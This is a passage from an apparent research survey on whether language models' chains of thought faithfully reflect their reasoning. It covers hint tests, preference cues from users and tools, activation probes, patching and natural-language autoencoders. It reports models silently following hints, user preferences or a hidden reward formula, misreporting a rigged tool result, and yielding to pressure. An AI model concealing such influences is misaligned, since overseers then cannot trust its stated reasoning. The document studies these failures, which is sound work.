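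They trained one model to suggest insertions and also tried random adjectives and adverbs. Together, these insertions changed the answer on 57% to 67% of the test items, depending on the dataset and the model. Where the answer changed, they found an explanation that omitted the inserted word for about half of the e-SNLI items and more than 80% of the CoS-E items. These figures don't estimate how often explanations are unfaithful in general, because trying more insertions would reveal more failures. The figures also depend on the assumption that the inserted word is itself the reason for the change. "Blue" might instead have drawn the model's attention to "tall". Atanasova and colleagues expect such cases to be rare but did not check.

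Their second test is a free-text counterpart of sufficiency. It builds a new question from the reasons in the explanation and checks whether the model gives the same answer. One model explained that "Just because people are talking does not mean they are having a chat." When the researchers then gave it the pair "People are talking" and "They are having a chat," it answered that the first implies the second, apparently contradicting its own explanation. The researchers found such conflicts in 8% to 10% of all e-SNLI items, although they could rebuild a question for fewer than half of the items.

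Siegel and colleagues found two flaws in the insertion test. A model could pass every time by copying the whole question into its explanation, since the copy would include the inserted word. The test also measures only whether the top answer changes, so a word that raises an answer's probability from 49% to 51% counts, but one that raises it from 1% to 49% does not.

Their correction measures how far the probabilities move. If $P$ and $Q$ are the model's probabilities for the possible answers before and after the insertion, the total variation distance is

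$$\text{TVD}(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_x |P(x) - Q(x)|$$

If the probability of "no" falls from 0.9 to 0.4 and that of "yes" rises from 0.1 to 0.6, the distance is 0.5. The faithfulness score is the correlation, over many insertions, between this distance and whether the explanation mentions the inserted word. A model that mentions every inserted word gets no credit, because its mentions don't distinguish influential words from the rest.

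The table gives results for Llama 2 70B when it answered first and explained afterwards. ECQA, like CoS-E, contains common-sense questions, and the task in ComVE is to identify which of two sentences defies common sense.

| Dataset | Omits a word that changed the answer | Correlation between influence and mention |
|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 29.3% | 0.411 |
| ECQA | 24.1% | 0.083 |
| ComVE | 70.0% | 0.172 |

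The ECQA explanations look the most faithful by the original test only because they are long and repeat much of the question, so they mention most of the influential words. The correlation between mention and influence is close to zero, so a mention is almost no evidence of a word's influence. Writing the explanation before the answer lowered the correlation on e-SNLI and ECQA but raised it on ComVE, so there is no general reason to prefer either order. Like the test it corrects, the method checks only whether a word appears in the explanation, not whether the explanation uses it sensibly.

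### Hints about the answer

To test chains of thought, researchers usually add a hint that points to a particular answer. *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin, Michael and colleagues, 2023) introduced this approach. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), Turpin and colleagues added features such as an authority's opinion or a pattern in the positions of the correct answers. These features regularly changed the models' answers, but the chains of thought did not mention them.

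*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to reasoning models, using six kinds of hint on multiple-choice questions. The model answers each question with and without a hint, and the test counts only the cases where it switches to the hinted answer. The disclosure rate, the share of these cases in which the chain acknowledges the hint, was 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Chains that left the hint out were longer than those that disclosed it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions. When training rewarded models for exploiting hints, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

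Young repeated the test on 12 open models, with 498 questions and hints that always pointed to a wrong answer. The hints changed 10,276 answers. Disclosure rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and had little relation to model size. DeepSeek-R1 disclosed 74.8%, almost twice the rate Chen and colleagues found. This difference doesn't show that the model had become more open about using hints, because Young's hints were more explicit, the criteria for disclosure were broader, and the model may have changed since the earlier test.

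How researchers recognise a disclosure matters a great deal. Young used two methods. In one, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. In the other, a reasoning chain counted as disclosing the hint if it contained certain keywords, and three language models judged the remaining chains.

| What the hint claims | Disclosure, Claude Sonnet 4 | Disclosure, keywords first |
|---|---|---|
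| The model chose this answer before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata contains this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| An automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| A leaked answer key gives this answer | 79.4% | 88.4% |

A chain may mention the professor and then argue for the answer as if the professor's opinion had made no difference. The keyword check accepts this chain, but a judge looking for dependence should reject it. Such chains probably account for much of the gap in the second row.

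Young also searched for keywords separately in the models' reasoning and in their final answers. On average, mentions of the hint appeared in 87.5% of the reasoning texts and 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, they appeared in 93.0% of the reasoning texts and none of the answers. Someone reading only the answers would therefore miss most disclosures.

Whether a hint is helpful or harmful may also affect how often models acknowledge it. Young describes an experiment by Cornish and Rogers on logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. This may be because a harmful hint conflicts with the answer the model would otherwise reach, which gives it something to discuss. If so, tests whose hints all point to wrong answers overestimate how often models acknowledge helpful hints.

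Mehta (2026), in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, reports much lower figures for 11 models tested in December 2025. The models mentioned the hint in 20.7% of trials. Among those with full samples, rates ranged from 2.0% for GPT-5.2 to 48.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. These figures aren't comparable with those of Chen and colleagues or Young, because Mehta counted every trial, including those where the hint had no effect, and a model has less reason to mention a hint it ignored.

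When Mehta asked the models afterwards whether they had noticed a hint, they said yes 99.4% of the time. Mehta takes this as evidence that they had seen the hints and chosen not to report them. This is poor evidence because the question was leading, and models prompted about hints can report ones that are not there. Instructions to look for hints and report them raised the rate of mentions to 100%, but the models also reported hints in 68.2% of control questions that contained none. The instructions also lowered accuracy by 15.9 percentage points and made the models more likely to follow the hints.

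### Preferences from users and tools

An agent can pick up a hint from an email or a search result as well as from the user's message. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, built FACE-Eval to test whether a hint's source affects whether the model discloses it. In one scenario, about a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees, the hint shows whether the user is liberal or conservative. It is either a summary of the user's views or raw material, such as emails or browsing history, from which the model must infer them. The same text appears either in the user's message or in the output of a tool.

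In FACE-Eval, a chain counts as disclosure only if it includes a stated decision to adapt the answer to the user's preference. Mentioning the cue is not enough. If 60 of 100 answers follow the preference and 45 of those come with such a statement, the disclosure rate is 45/60, or 75%. The other 15 answers, 15% of the total, are what Gema and colleagues call unverbalized adoption.

All 15 open models disclosed the cue less often when it came from a tool than when it came from the user, by between 8 percentage points (GLM 5.2) and 77 (OLMo 3.1-32B). All 15 also disclosed it less often when they had to infer the preference from raw material than when they were given a summary. Difficulty in reading the raw material doesn't seem to explain this gap. In a separate test, 11 of the models identified the preferred side more than 80% of the time, and when the researchers compared cues that the models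 rated as equally clear, disclosure was still about 13 to 14 points higher for the summaries.

It is less certain that the cues caused all the answers counted as following them. Each scenario has two opposing sides, so an answer can match the user's preference by coincidence. A model that ignored the cue and always took the same side would match it half the time. In the four conditions, between 43% and 58% of answers matched the preference. Gema and colleagues reduced the problem by leaving out cases where the model took a firm position without a cue, but some coincidental matches may remain. The match rate was lowest for cues that models had to infer from a tool's output. If those cues had less influence, disclosure may be low there partly because models had nothing to disclose in some answers.

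Telling models to name the source of all relevant information narrowed the gap between tools and users in unverbalized adoption (following a cue without mentioning it) for seven models and widened it for four. In the Qwen models, the gap narrowed mostly because the models disclosed the user's cues less. Telling models that someone would monitor their reasoning changed the gap by at most 7 percentage points.

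Gema and colleagues also asked another model, GPT-5.6-Luna, to detect when a model had adapted its answer to a preference. It scored between 0.71 and 0.73, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Reading the chain of thought in addition to the conversation and the answer raised the score by only 0.01 to 0.02 for cues from users and made no clear difference for cues from tools.

### Omission and unfaithfulness

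Zaman and Srivastava (2026), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object to calling a chain of thought unfaithful because it omits a hint. A language model computes across many components at once, and a chain of thought has to leave something out when it compresses that computation into a single sequence of text. They argue that a missing hint may therefore show that the explanation is incomplete, even if what it contains matches the model's reasoning.

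This dispute is partly about definitions. Barez and colleagues, whose title Zaman and Srivastava's responds to, count completeness as a condition of faithfulness, so by their definition an explanation that omits an influential hint is unfaithful. If completeness is a separate property, the omission doesn't settle whether the rest of the chain is accurate. Zaman and Srivastava offer three kinds of evidence that the rest is often accurate.

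They first ran the usual hint test on three small models with three kinds of hint: a professor's opinion, an answer in the metadata, and black squares marking one option. The test labelled at least 80% of the relevant chains unfaithful in every setting. They then applied two other tests to those chains. The first replaces the chain with three dots and counts it as faithful if the answer changes. It reclassified more than 20% of the chains as faithful in many settings, and 60% for Llama-3.2-3B with black squares. The second makes the model unlearn individual reasoning steps and counts a chain as faithful if any one of them matters. In every setting for Llama-3.2-3B, it reclassified at least half of the chains it could assess. With two larger models, the three-dots test reclassified up to 72% of the chains for black squares but almost none for metadata, except with Qwen-3-32B on one dataset.

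These results show that many of the chains affected the answer or contained a step the model relied on, but not that the chains gave the real reason for the answer. Suppose a professor's remark leads a model to write an argument for "yes", and that argument then leads it to answer "yes". Replacing the argument with dots might change the answer, so the chain would pass the test, but a reader still wouldn't know why the model had argued for "yes".

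For the second kind of evidence, Zaman and Srivastava drew 128 replies to each question. If $n$ of them switch to the hinted answer and $c$ of those mention the hint, the chance of finding at least one mention among $k$ replies is

$$\text{faithful@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

Averaged over the questions, this came close to 0.9 at $k = 16$ for Gemma-3-4B with the professor's hint, but stayed below 0.5 for the two small Llama models. With metadata and black squares, drawing more replies hardly raised the average for the small models. Zaman and Srivastava take the rise for the professor's hint as a sign that models reason about the hint in every reply but only sometimes have room to mention it.

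The measure can't support that reading, because it rises with $k$ whenever any reply mentions the hint. If 4 of 40 replies do, faithful@1 is 0.10 and faithful@16 is about 0.88. A model that discloses a hint at random one time in ten would produce the same figures. Zaman and Srivastava reply that random disclosure would lead to similar growth for every kind of hint. But faithful@k stays near zero for a kind of hint that models almost never disclose, so different base rates are enough to explain the pattern. The experiment also sampled more replies without allowing longer replies. It shows that a model can sometimes disclose a hint it usually omits, but this is little help to a user who receives one reply.

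The third kind of evidence is the strongest. Zaman and Srivastava separated the effect that a hint has directly on the answer from the effect it has through a chain that doesn't mention it. Let $x$ be the question and $c$ the chain the model writes for it, and let $x_h$ and $c_h$ be the question and chain with the hint. If $p_h$ is the probability of the hinted answer, the direct and indirect effects are

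$$\text{NDE} = \mathbb{E}[p_h(x_h, c) - p_h(x, c)], \qquad \text{NIE} = \mathbb{E}[p_h(x, c_h) - p_h(x, c)]$$

Suppose the hinted answer starts with a probability of 0.10. Adding the hint but keeping the old chain raises it to 0.25, a direct effect of 0.15. Leaving the hint out but using the chain it led to raises the probability from 0.10 to 0.40, an indirect effect of 0.30. With the professor's hint, the indirect effect differed reliably from zero for all three small models on all three datasets. The direct effect was generally larger than the indirect effect for metadata and smaller for black squares.

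A chain of reasoning can pass a hint's influence on to the answer without mentioning the hint, so the model has not always fixed its answer before writing the chain. For someone checking the reasoning, this may be worse than a chain that has no effect on the answer, because the text looks like an independent argument but helps to produce the answer the hint suggested.

Zaman and Srivastava acknowledge a weakness in their data. Their automatic judge missed about two thirds of the chains that disclosed a hint, and most of the chains it marked as disclosing one did not. They repeated the first comparison using only chains that contained none of the hint's words and reached the same conclusions. They claim that omitting a hint isn't enough to prove a chain of thought unfaithful, not that all chains are faithful.

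### Reversed questions

Calling an explanation incomplete is a less convincing defence when a model gives incompatible arguments for the same answer. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, found such cases without planting any hints. In separate conversations, they asked models whether X is bigger than Y and whether Y is bigger than X, comparing properties such as location, length and release date. One correct answer must be "yes" and the other "no".

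In one example, Gemini 2.5 Flash was asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It correctly answered "no", because India is in the northern hemisphere and Argentina is in the southern. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it again answered "no", and its stated reason was that "south of" means little for places on different continents. It answered "no" to the first question in 198 of 200 replies and to the second in 126 of 200.

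Arcuschin and colleagues tested 15 models on 4,834 pairs, with ten replies to each question. They counted a pair as unfaithful if it met all of these conditions:

- The model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points.
- On questions of that type, the model favoured "yes" or "no" by at least 5 points.
- The question it got wrong more often was the one whose correct answer went against that preference.

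The rates ranged from 0.04% (two pairs) for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking to 13.49% for GPT-4o-mini. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 0.37%. When Arcuschin and colleagues collected more replies from the eight models with the lowest rates, an average of 76% of the flagged pairs still met the conditions. However, they put the remaining ambiguity in their data at around 2%, so a few badly posed questions could account for the very lowest rates.

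A model might also contradict itself because the wording of a question affects which facts it recalls. If it recalls one release date for a film in the first conversation and a different date in the second, its reasoning could be faithful both times. For the typical model, changed facts were the only pattern in about half of the flagged pairs. But in about 18%, the model used the same facts and changed its argument, as with the river, where neither argument would look suspicious on its own. Differences in recall can't explain those pairs. They fit a bias toward "yes" or "no" that doesn't appear in the chain, although the test establishes this only by comparing replies.

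### Pressure from the user

A user can also push for a different answer after the model has given one. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds*, had models answer a question and then face eight objections, such as "Are you sure?" or a claim that experts disagree. In one case, Qwen3-32B's reasoning again reached the correct answer and ended "The answer is C," but its reply to the user gave D.

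The researchers looked at the first time each correct answer turned wrong and checked whether the reasoning still reached the right conclusion. They ran Qwen3-32B both with and without its separate thinking text.

| Questions | Thinking | Correct answers that turned wrong | Share with correct reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Consistency (general knowledge) | on | 12.0% | 50.7% |
| MT-Consistency | off | 30.1% | 12.8% |
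| MMLU-Pro (harder exam questions) | on | 17.5% | 50.0% |
| MMLU-Pro | off | 37.1% | 14.6% |

Li and colleagues conclude that the reasoning channel creates the gap between reasoning and answer, but the table supports a weaker claim. Multiplying the last two columns shows that correct reasoning with a wrong answer occurred for about 6% of the initially correct MT-Consistency answers with thinking on and 4% with it off, and for about 9% and 5% on MMLU-Pro. The last column differs so much mainly because thinking prevented most of the cases in which both the reasoning and the answer became wrong. The other two models in the study changed too few answers to show whether Li and colleagues' conclusion holds.

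These failures differ from an undisclosed hint, because anyone who reads the end of the reasoning can see that it contradicts the answer. They are harder to repair than to notice. When Li and colleagues had the model rewrite its answer to match its reasoning, accuracy fell by 2.6 points on MT-Consistency and 1.7 on MMLU-Pro. After repeated objections, the reasoning also contained the wrong option, and the model often chose that instead.

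*Talked Out of the Truth* (Islam, Okuyama and colleagues, 2026) reports nearly the opposite pattern for five models that answer questions about images. When a user asserted a wrong answer, the models yielded to it at similar rates in their reasoning and in their answers. For Gemini-3-Flash-Preview, the average rates for a single message were 17.9% for reasoning and 17.0% for answers. On mathematical figures, restoring the reasoning the model had written without pressure recovered 79.2% of the lost answers.

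Li and colleagues judge the reasoning by the option it finally reaches, while Islam and colleagues count a failure whenever the reasoning shows any sign of treating the user's claim as grounds for reconsidering. Reasoning that wavers and then returns to the right option would count as sound in the first study and could count as a failure in the second. The studies also use different models and tasks, so neither result can safely be generalized to other models under pressure.

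### Hints in systems with a bottleneck

Suppose someone adds "A professor thinks the answer is yes" to the museum question, and Faithful CoT changes its answer to "yes". The language model must have put the remark's effect into the code, for instance by shortening the ride to 20 minutes. Readers can find the line that produced the new answer, but they won't find any mention of the professor. Under a hint test, the code would therefore count as unfaithful, even though it alone determines the answer.

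It is more useful to compare the records the system produces with and without the hint. If the records differ, the comparison shows where the hint took effect. If the records are identical but the answers differ, and repeated runs rule out chance, the hint is affecting the answer in a way the records don't capture.

In Creswell and Shanahan's system, the professor's remark could change which statements the selection model picks, but the trace format cannot record the remark, so the disclosure rate would be close to zero. After Markovian training, the model writes its chain in ordinary language and could mention the professor, so the usual hint test makes sense.

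Factored decomposition limits which steps a hint can affect. A hint in the original question, such as a professor's opinion about the answer, can influence which subquestions the model generates and how it combines the results. But the prompt for a separate call given only the subquestion "How long does the bus ride take?" would not contain the professor's opinion.

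## Measuring the model's internal state

With hint tests and edited chains, researchers judge a model by what it writes. They can also examine its activations, the long lists of numbers it computes for every token it reads or writes. The model revises each list in a series of layers, and the numbers in the last layer determine the next token.

A probe is a simple classifier that predicts something about the model, such as its eventual answer, from its activations. Researchers train the probe on questions where they know the outcome and test it on new ones. If the probe predicts well, the activations contain the information, but the model may not use it.

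Steering tests whether the model uses the information found in its activations. Researchers add a chosen list of numbers to the activations while the model runs, such as one that should push the model towards "yes", and see whether the answer changes.

Activation patching copies activations from one run of a model into another. Suppose a model answers the museum question twice, once with the flight landing at 14:10 and once at 13:10. If copying the activations for the landing time from the second run into the first changes the answer from "no" to "yes", those activations carry information that affects the answer.

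### Answers that a probe can read in advance

In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso tested whether five open chat models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters commit to an answer before they reason. The models answered yes-or-no questions about anachronisms, logic, acceptable social behaviour and the plausibility of sentences about sport. Each prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:", and the researchers recorded the activations at the final colon, before the model had written anything.

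To build a probe, they took the average activations for questions that the model went on to answer "yes" and subtracted the average for those it answered "no":

$$w = \mu_{\text{yes}} - \mu_{\text{no}}$$

The probe predicts "yes" more strongly when the activations for a new question point more closely in the direction $w$. The researchers scored each probe by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random "yes" question above a random "no" question. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect probe scores 1. The table averages the results over the five models.

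| Task | AUC before the reasoning | Accuracy gained from reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.996 | 1.2 points |
| Social behaviour | 0.996 | −0.2 points |
| Sport | 0.910 | 9.4 points |
| Logic | 0.748 | 9.7 points |

They then steered the models by adding multiples of $w$ to the activations for every token after the prompt. As a control, they added equally large changes in random directions at right angles to $w$. Steering along $w$ changed more answers than the control for every model and task, and the difference was largest in the two biggest models. The control also changed some answers, because any strong disturbance damages a model's reasoning, and a model that is guessing between two options changes its answer half the time.

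When steering produced a wrong answer, the reasoning often changed to support it, which the researchers call confabulation. In one example, a model wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player and answered accordingly. In other cases, which they call non-entailment, the model wrote true premises and then gave an answer that didn't follow from them. Some chains of reasoning had both false premises and an answer that didn't follow from them, and these became more common as the steering got stronger.

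Cox and colleagues argue that in the non-entailment cases, steering changed the answer without going through the written reasoning. But they steered every token, including the answer, so they may have directly pushed the model towards a different last word. They acknowledge this and leave open whether steering changes an earlier commitment to an answer. The Messi example suggests another route, in which a false premise may have helped to produce the wrong answer it supports. In the one reasoning model they tried, a probe could predict the answer to some extent, but steering seldom changed it.

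### Sums worked out during the reasoning

In *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026) found almost the opposite on artificial arithmetic problems such as `A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?`. The model follows the format of three worked examples, writing that B is 5 and then that A is 6. The researchers trained a separate probe for each token position, layer and variable, and looked for the first position where a probe could read that variable's value with more than 90% accuracy.

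The tests on this type of problem covered nine open models with 3 to 34 billion parameters. Before the reasoning began, the best probe for each model identified the final answer correctly between 17.8% and 26.0% of the time. The figure was exactly 17.8% for five of the models, which suggests that those probes did no better than always guessing the most common digit. During the reasoning, probe accuracy reached 93.2% for the smallest model and 100% for the others.

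Kudo and colleagues also patched activations between problems with different answers. Patching the written reasoning could switch the final answer to the other problem's answer, while patching the question had little effect. In Qwen2.5-7B, successful patches were mostly at the last place a needed number appeared. For example, to write the 5 in "A = 1 + 5", the model relied on the step "B = 5" just before it. The researchers held the surrounding text fixed, so the results show that the answer depends on the written steps, but they don't show whether something in the model had determined those steps before it wrote them.

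Differences between the tasks explain much of the disagreement between the two studies. As Kudo and colleagues point out, a model can often judge a sentence about sport from what it already knows, whereas their sums need several steps. Cox and colleagues' probes were also weakest on logic, the task most like the sums. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, reports that written reasoning mainly helps with mathematics and symbolic logic. It also describes evidence that a model's number of layers limits how many steps it can take without writing them out.

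But difficulty can't be the whole explanation. Some of Kudo and colleagues' problems begin with a sum as simple as `A = 2 + 3`, yet in Qwen2.5-7B the probe could read the result before the reasoning began only 49.2% of the time. A model of that size can surely add 2 and 3. The worked examples may have led it to delay the addition until it wrote out that step, or it may have stored the result in a form that a simple probe can't read. The probes in the two studies also had different tasks. A slight leaning towards "yes" is enough to raise an AUC above 0.5, but identifying one of ten digits takes more information.

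### Predicting an answer and explaining it

A probe can accurately predict a model's final answer before that answer is fixed. Suppose a model has an early guess on each of 100 questions, and its reasoning then confirms 90 of these guesses and overturns 10. A probe that detects the early guess will predict 90% of the final answers. But the reasoning may have determined all 100 answers, because it could have overturned any of the other 90 guesses if the calculation had come out differently.

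Some of Cox and colleagues' own results are consistent with this view. Their probes could predict the models' answers to questions about anachronisms almost perfectly. Most of these answers stayed the same when the researchers replaced the chain of reasoning with dots, so the models didn't need the reasoning. But when the researchers substituted a chain that argued for the opposite answer, every model changed more than half of its answers. The "pre-committed" answers that changed were closer to provisional guesses.

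Reasoning also improved accuracy about as much on sport as on logic, even though the answers about sport were much easier to predict. On logic, the probe's AUC before the reasoning was 0.878, so the early activations evidently contained a good deal of information about the final answer. Yet Gemma 2 9B scored 65.4% when it answered directly and 89.6% with reasoning.

A model can also lose a correct intermediate answer. When Llama 3.2 3B made a mistake in Kudo and colleagues' sums, the probe often found the correct value earlier in the reasoning. A more direct test of commitment would use questions where the probe's early reading differs from the final answer, and find the step where the reading changes. If editing that step changes the final answer back to the early one, the model was using its reasoning.

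### Patching the whole chain

Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026), in *When Chains of Thought Don't Matter*, used patching to measure how much an answer depends on the whole chain. They ran a model with and without a chain of thought, then replaced the activations at the chain's positions with matched activations from the run without one. They measured how far this reduced the log-probability of a reference answer, $\Delta_{\text{cot}}$. As a control, they patched the same number of random positions outside the chain and measured the fall again, $\Delta_{\text{ctrl}}$. Their score for the chain's influence is

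$$\text{CMI} = \frac{\max(0,\ \Delta_{\text{cot}} - \Delta_{\text{ctrl}})}{\Delta_{\text{cot}} + \Delta_{\text{ctrl}}}$$

If patching the chain lowers the log-probability by 3 and the control lowers it by 1, the score is 2/4, or 0.5. The researchers take a score of 0 as a sign that the answer bypasses the chain completely.

Of the eight prompts in the main experiment, the two question-answering prompts scored 0, the three arithmetic prompts scored between 0 and 0.125, and the three logic prompts scored 0, 0.37 and 0.56. The highest score came from a logic problem that the model got wrong, so a chain can influence an answer by leading the model into an error.

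Sathyanarayanan and colleagues conclude that bypassing the chain is the dominant pattern, which is a lot to infer from eight prompts and a very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. The score is also 0 whenever the control does as much damage as patching the chain, even if both do a lot. The control effects were large for one of the question-answering prompts and for the logic prompt that scored 0. Averaging over layers also hides some influence, since two arithmetic prompts averaged 0.125 or less but reached the maximum score of 1 at particular layers.

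The log-probabilities raise a further doubt, because the model gave the reference answer a probability of less than one in 200,000 on every prompt, including those marked correct. The model may have worded its answers differently, but if so, the experiment measured changes in the probability of text that the model would almost never write. The low scores for question answering agree with the other evidence that reasoning matters less in that task, but they add little to it.

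Chen, Plaat and van Stein, in *How Does Chain of Thought Think?*, patched smaller units, the "features" found by sparse autoencoders. These networks rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few features, each ideally with a single meaning. They gave two models school maths problems, either alone or after three worked solutions, and copied features from the runs with worked solutions into the runs without them. This made the correct answer more likely in Pythia-2.8B but had no reliable effect in Pythia-70M. The useful information was spread across many features, not just those that differed most between the runs.

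They conclude that chain of thought makes reasoning more faithful in sufficiently large models. But they measured the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning of its own. The experiment shows that worked examples change a model's internal state in a useful way. It doesn't show that a chain the model writes explains its answer. Even the larger model, with 2.8 billion parameters, is small by current standards.

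### Unlearning a step

Deleting a sentence from a chain of thought leaves the model's knowledge intact, so the model may still use the fact without writing it. In *Measuring Chain of Thought Faithfulness by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, Tutek and colleagues (2025) try to remove the knowledge. Suppose a model answers "yes" when asked whether a suit of armour conducts electricity, and one step in its reasoning is "Metals conduct electricity". They train the model to make that step less likely, with a penalty that discourages other changes in its behaviour. They then ask the original and edited models to answer without writing any reasoning. If only the edited model answers "no", the step probably contained something that the original model used.

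They score the results in two ways. The "hard" score, which Zaman and Srivastava used, passes the whole chain if a single step is influential. This favors long chains, which have more chances to pass. The "soft" score measures how much each step lowers the probability of the original answer, so it can identify the steps that matter most.

Neither model writes reasoning during the test, so this method measures explanatory rather than causal faithfulness. It checks whether the chain states knowledge that the model relies on when it answers directly. Zaman and Srivastava note that the method works only when the model gives the same answer with and without reasoning. This excludes questions where reasoning changed the answer, which are the ones where the chain is most likely to have mattered.

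An unchanged answer can mean that the chain was unfaithful, that the training failed to remove the knowledge, or that the model had another way to reach the answer. Tutek and colleagues therefore treat the share of chains that pass as a lower bound on faithfulness. The bound holds only if the answers changed because the model lost the knowledge stated in the step. Unlearning "Metals conduct electricity" might also damage what the model knows about armour, and then a changed answer would be little evidence that the model had relied on the step.

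### Translating activations into text

Probes and patching require researchers to decide in advance what to look for. A tool that translated activations into ordinary language could reveal influences they hadn't thought of. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that such a tool has become more urgent for Anthropic, the developer of Claude, because Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Its text may therefore reveal less about how it reached an answer. This improvement is also a reason not to assume that Kudo and colleagues' results, from much smaller models, apply to current ones.

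In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a language model together. One copy, the verbalizer, turns the activations at a single token into a short description. The other, the reconstructor, predicts the activations from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction. After training, the reconstructions captured 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations.

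In one of their cases, Claude Opus 4.6 had to solve an arithmetic problem by running code. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. The translations suggested that it had worked out 491 before calling the tool and then relied on that result. A separate method, which traces how features influence one another, also showed that the model had computed the answer in advance and gave it more weight than the tool's output. A log of this run would show a tool call followed by a correct answer, although the answer didn't come from the tool.

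The translations need their own faithfulness tests because training rewards reconstruction rather than truth. The verbalizer often produces false claims about the text the model is processing. One translation, for a passage about Korean historical records, included a specific source that the passage didn't mention. Broad themes were right more often than specific details, and claims that recurred at several tokens were more likely to be true. Deleting true claims harmed reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to show whether an individual claim was true.

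The description is a bottleneck between the two copies, so it could contain a hidden code, as in Markovian training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reworded the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, which is good evidence that most of the information is in the ordinary meaning of the text.

The researchers also tested whether a translation had identified something that affected the model's output. The user asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, but the translations did. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the translations, used the reconstructor to turn the difference into a steering direction, and applied it to the model. This made odd numbers more common,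 and the effect was larger than with random steering. Since the edit didn't name any number, it probably changed how the model represented the reward, not just which words it favoured.

Such an experiment supports one claim in one setting. The analysis of false claims covers only statements about the input, which readers can check against the text. They have no similar way to check a statement that the model is planning or suspects something. The verbalizer starts as a copy of a language model that has learned to summarise text, so it could infer a likely motive from the context, much as a model can when it writes a post-hoc rationale.

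Other tools list words associated with a model's intermediate activations instead of writing descriptions. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, present a preliminary improvement to one of these tools. Their version, the J++ lens, discards groups of activations that give poor readings and filters out spurious words. In their tests, it was more reliable than earlier versions at finding the intermediate results a model used.

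According to Lindsey, Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly to understand models' mechanisms fully. Over the past year it has shifted towards research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, including improving and evaluating ways to monitor models through their activations.

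## Predicting behaviour from an explanation

A reader who knows how a system decides should be better at predicting what it will do. An explanation's simulatability is how much it helps an observer, either a person or another model, predict the system's behaviour.

Suppose an observer learns that the museum system answered "no" and has to predict its answers to 100 related questions with other flights, buses and closing times. The observer gets 70 right. After reading the system's explanation about the 15:00 bus and the 40-minute ride, the observer gets 79 right, a gain of 9 percentage points. The score without the explanation is essential to the test because an observer can often predict a competent system's answer by working out the correct one.

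### Explanations that give away the answer

The test is too easy if the observer has to predict the same answer that the explanation defends. "The passenger will be late, so the answer is no" lets anyone predict "no" without learning how the system decides. This problem is known as leakage. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, corrected for it using a trained observer, the language model T5. It predicted each answer from the question alone, from the explanation alone, and from both. An explanation counted as leaking if T5 could predict the answer from it without the question. Their score is

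$$\text{LAS} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\Delta_{\text{leaking}} + \Delta_{\text{non-leaking}})$$

where each $\Delta$ is the average gain in accuracy, within that group, from adding the explanation to the question. Suppose 80 of 100 explanations leak and raise accuracy from 70% to 95%, while the other 20 lower it from 70% to 60%. The ordinary gain is 18 points, but the adjusted score is (25 − 10)/2, or 7.5.

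The table gives results for the common-sense questions in CoS-E.

| Who or what wrote the explanation | Observer's accuracy | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|
| People | 90.1% | 14.7 |
| A model that defends every option before choosing one | 88.5% | 10.3 |
| A model that explains, then answers | 82.2% | 3.8 |
| A model that answers, then explains | 92.3% | −1.3 |
| A model that answers and explains separately | 81.1% | −7.1 |

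The model that answered first had the most predictable answers, but its adjusted score was no better than zero. A weakness of the correction is that it counts both groups equally, even if one is very small. Hase and colleagues estimate that 97% of the human explanations in e-SNLI leak, so half of the score on e-SNLI depends on about 3% of the explanations.

They don't consider it a fault for an explanation to leak the answer, since a good argument for an answer usually reveals it. Crowd workers rated leaking explanations higher, but the ratings had little relation to the adjusted score. This is further evidence that ratings measure plausibility.

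*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) tries to avoid leakage by showing its observer only highlighted parts of the input, which add no new information. However, the choice of highlights can still encode an answer, as a single pixel did in Jethani and colleagues' work.

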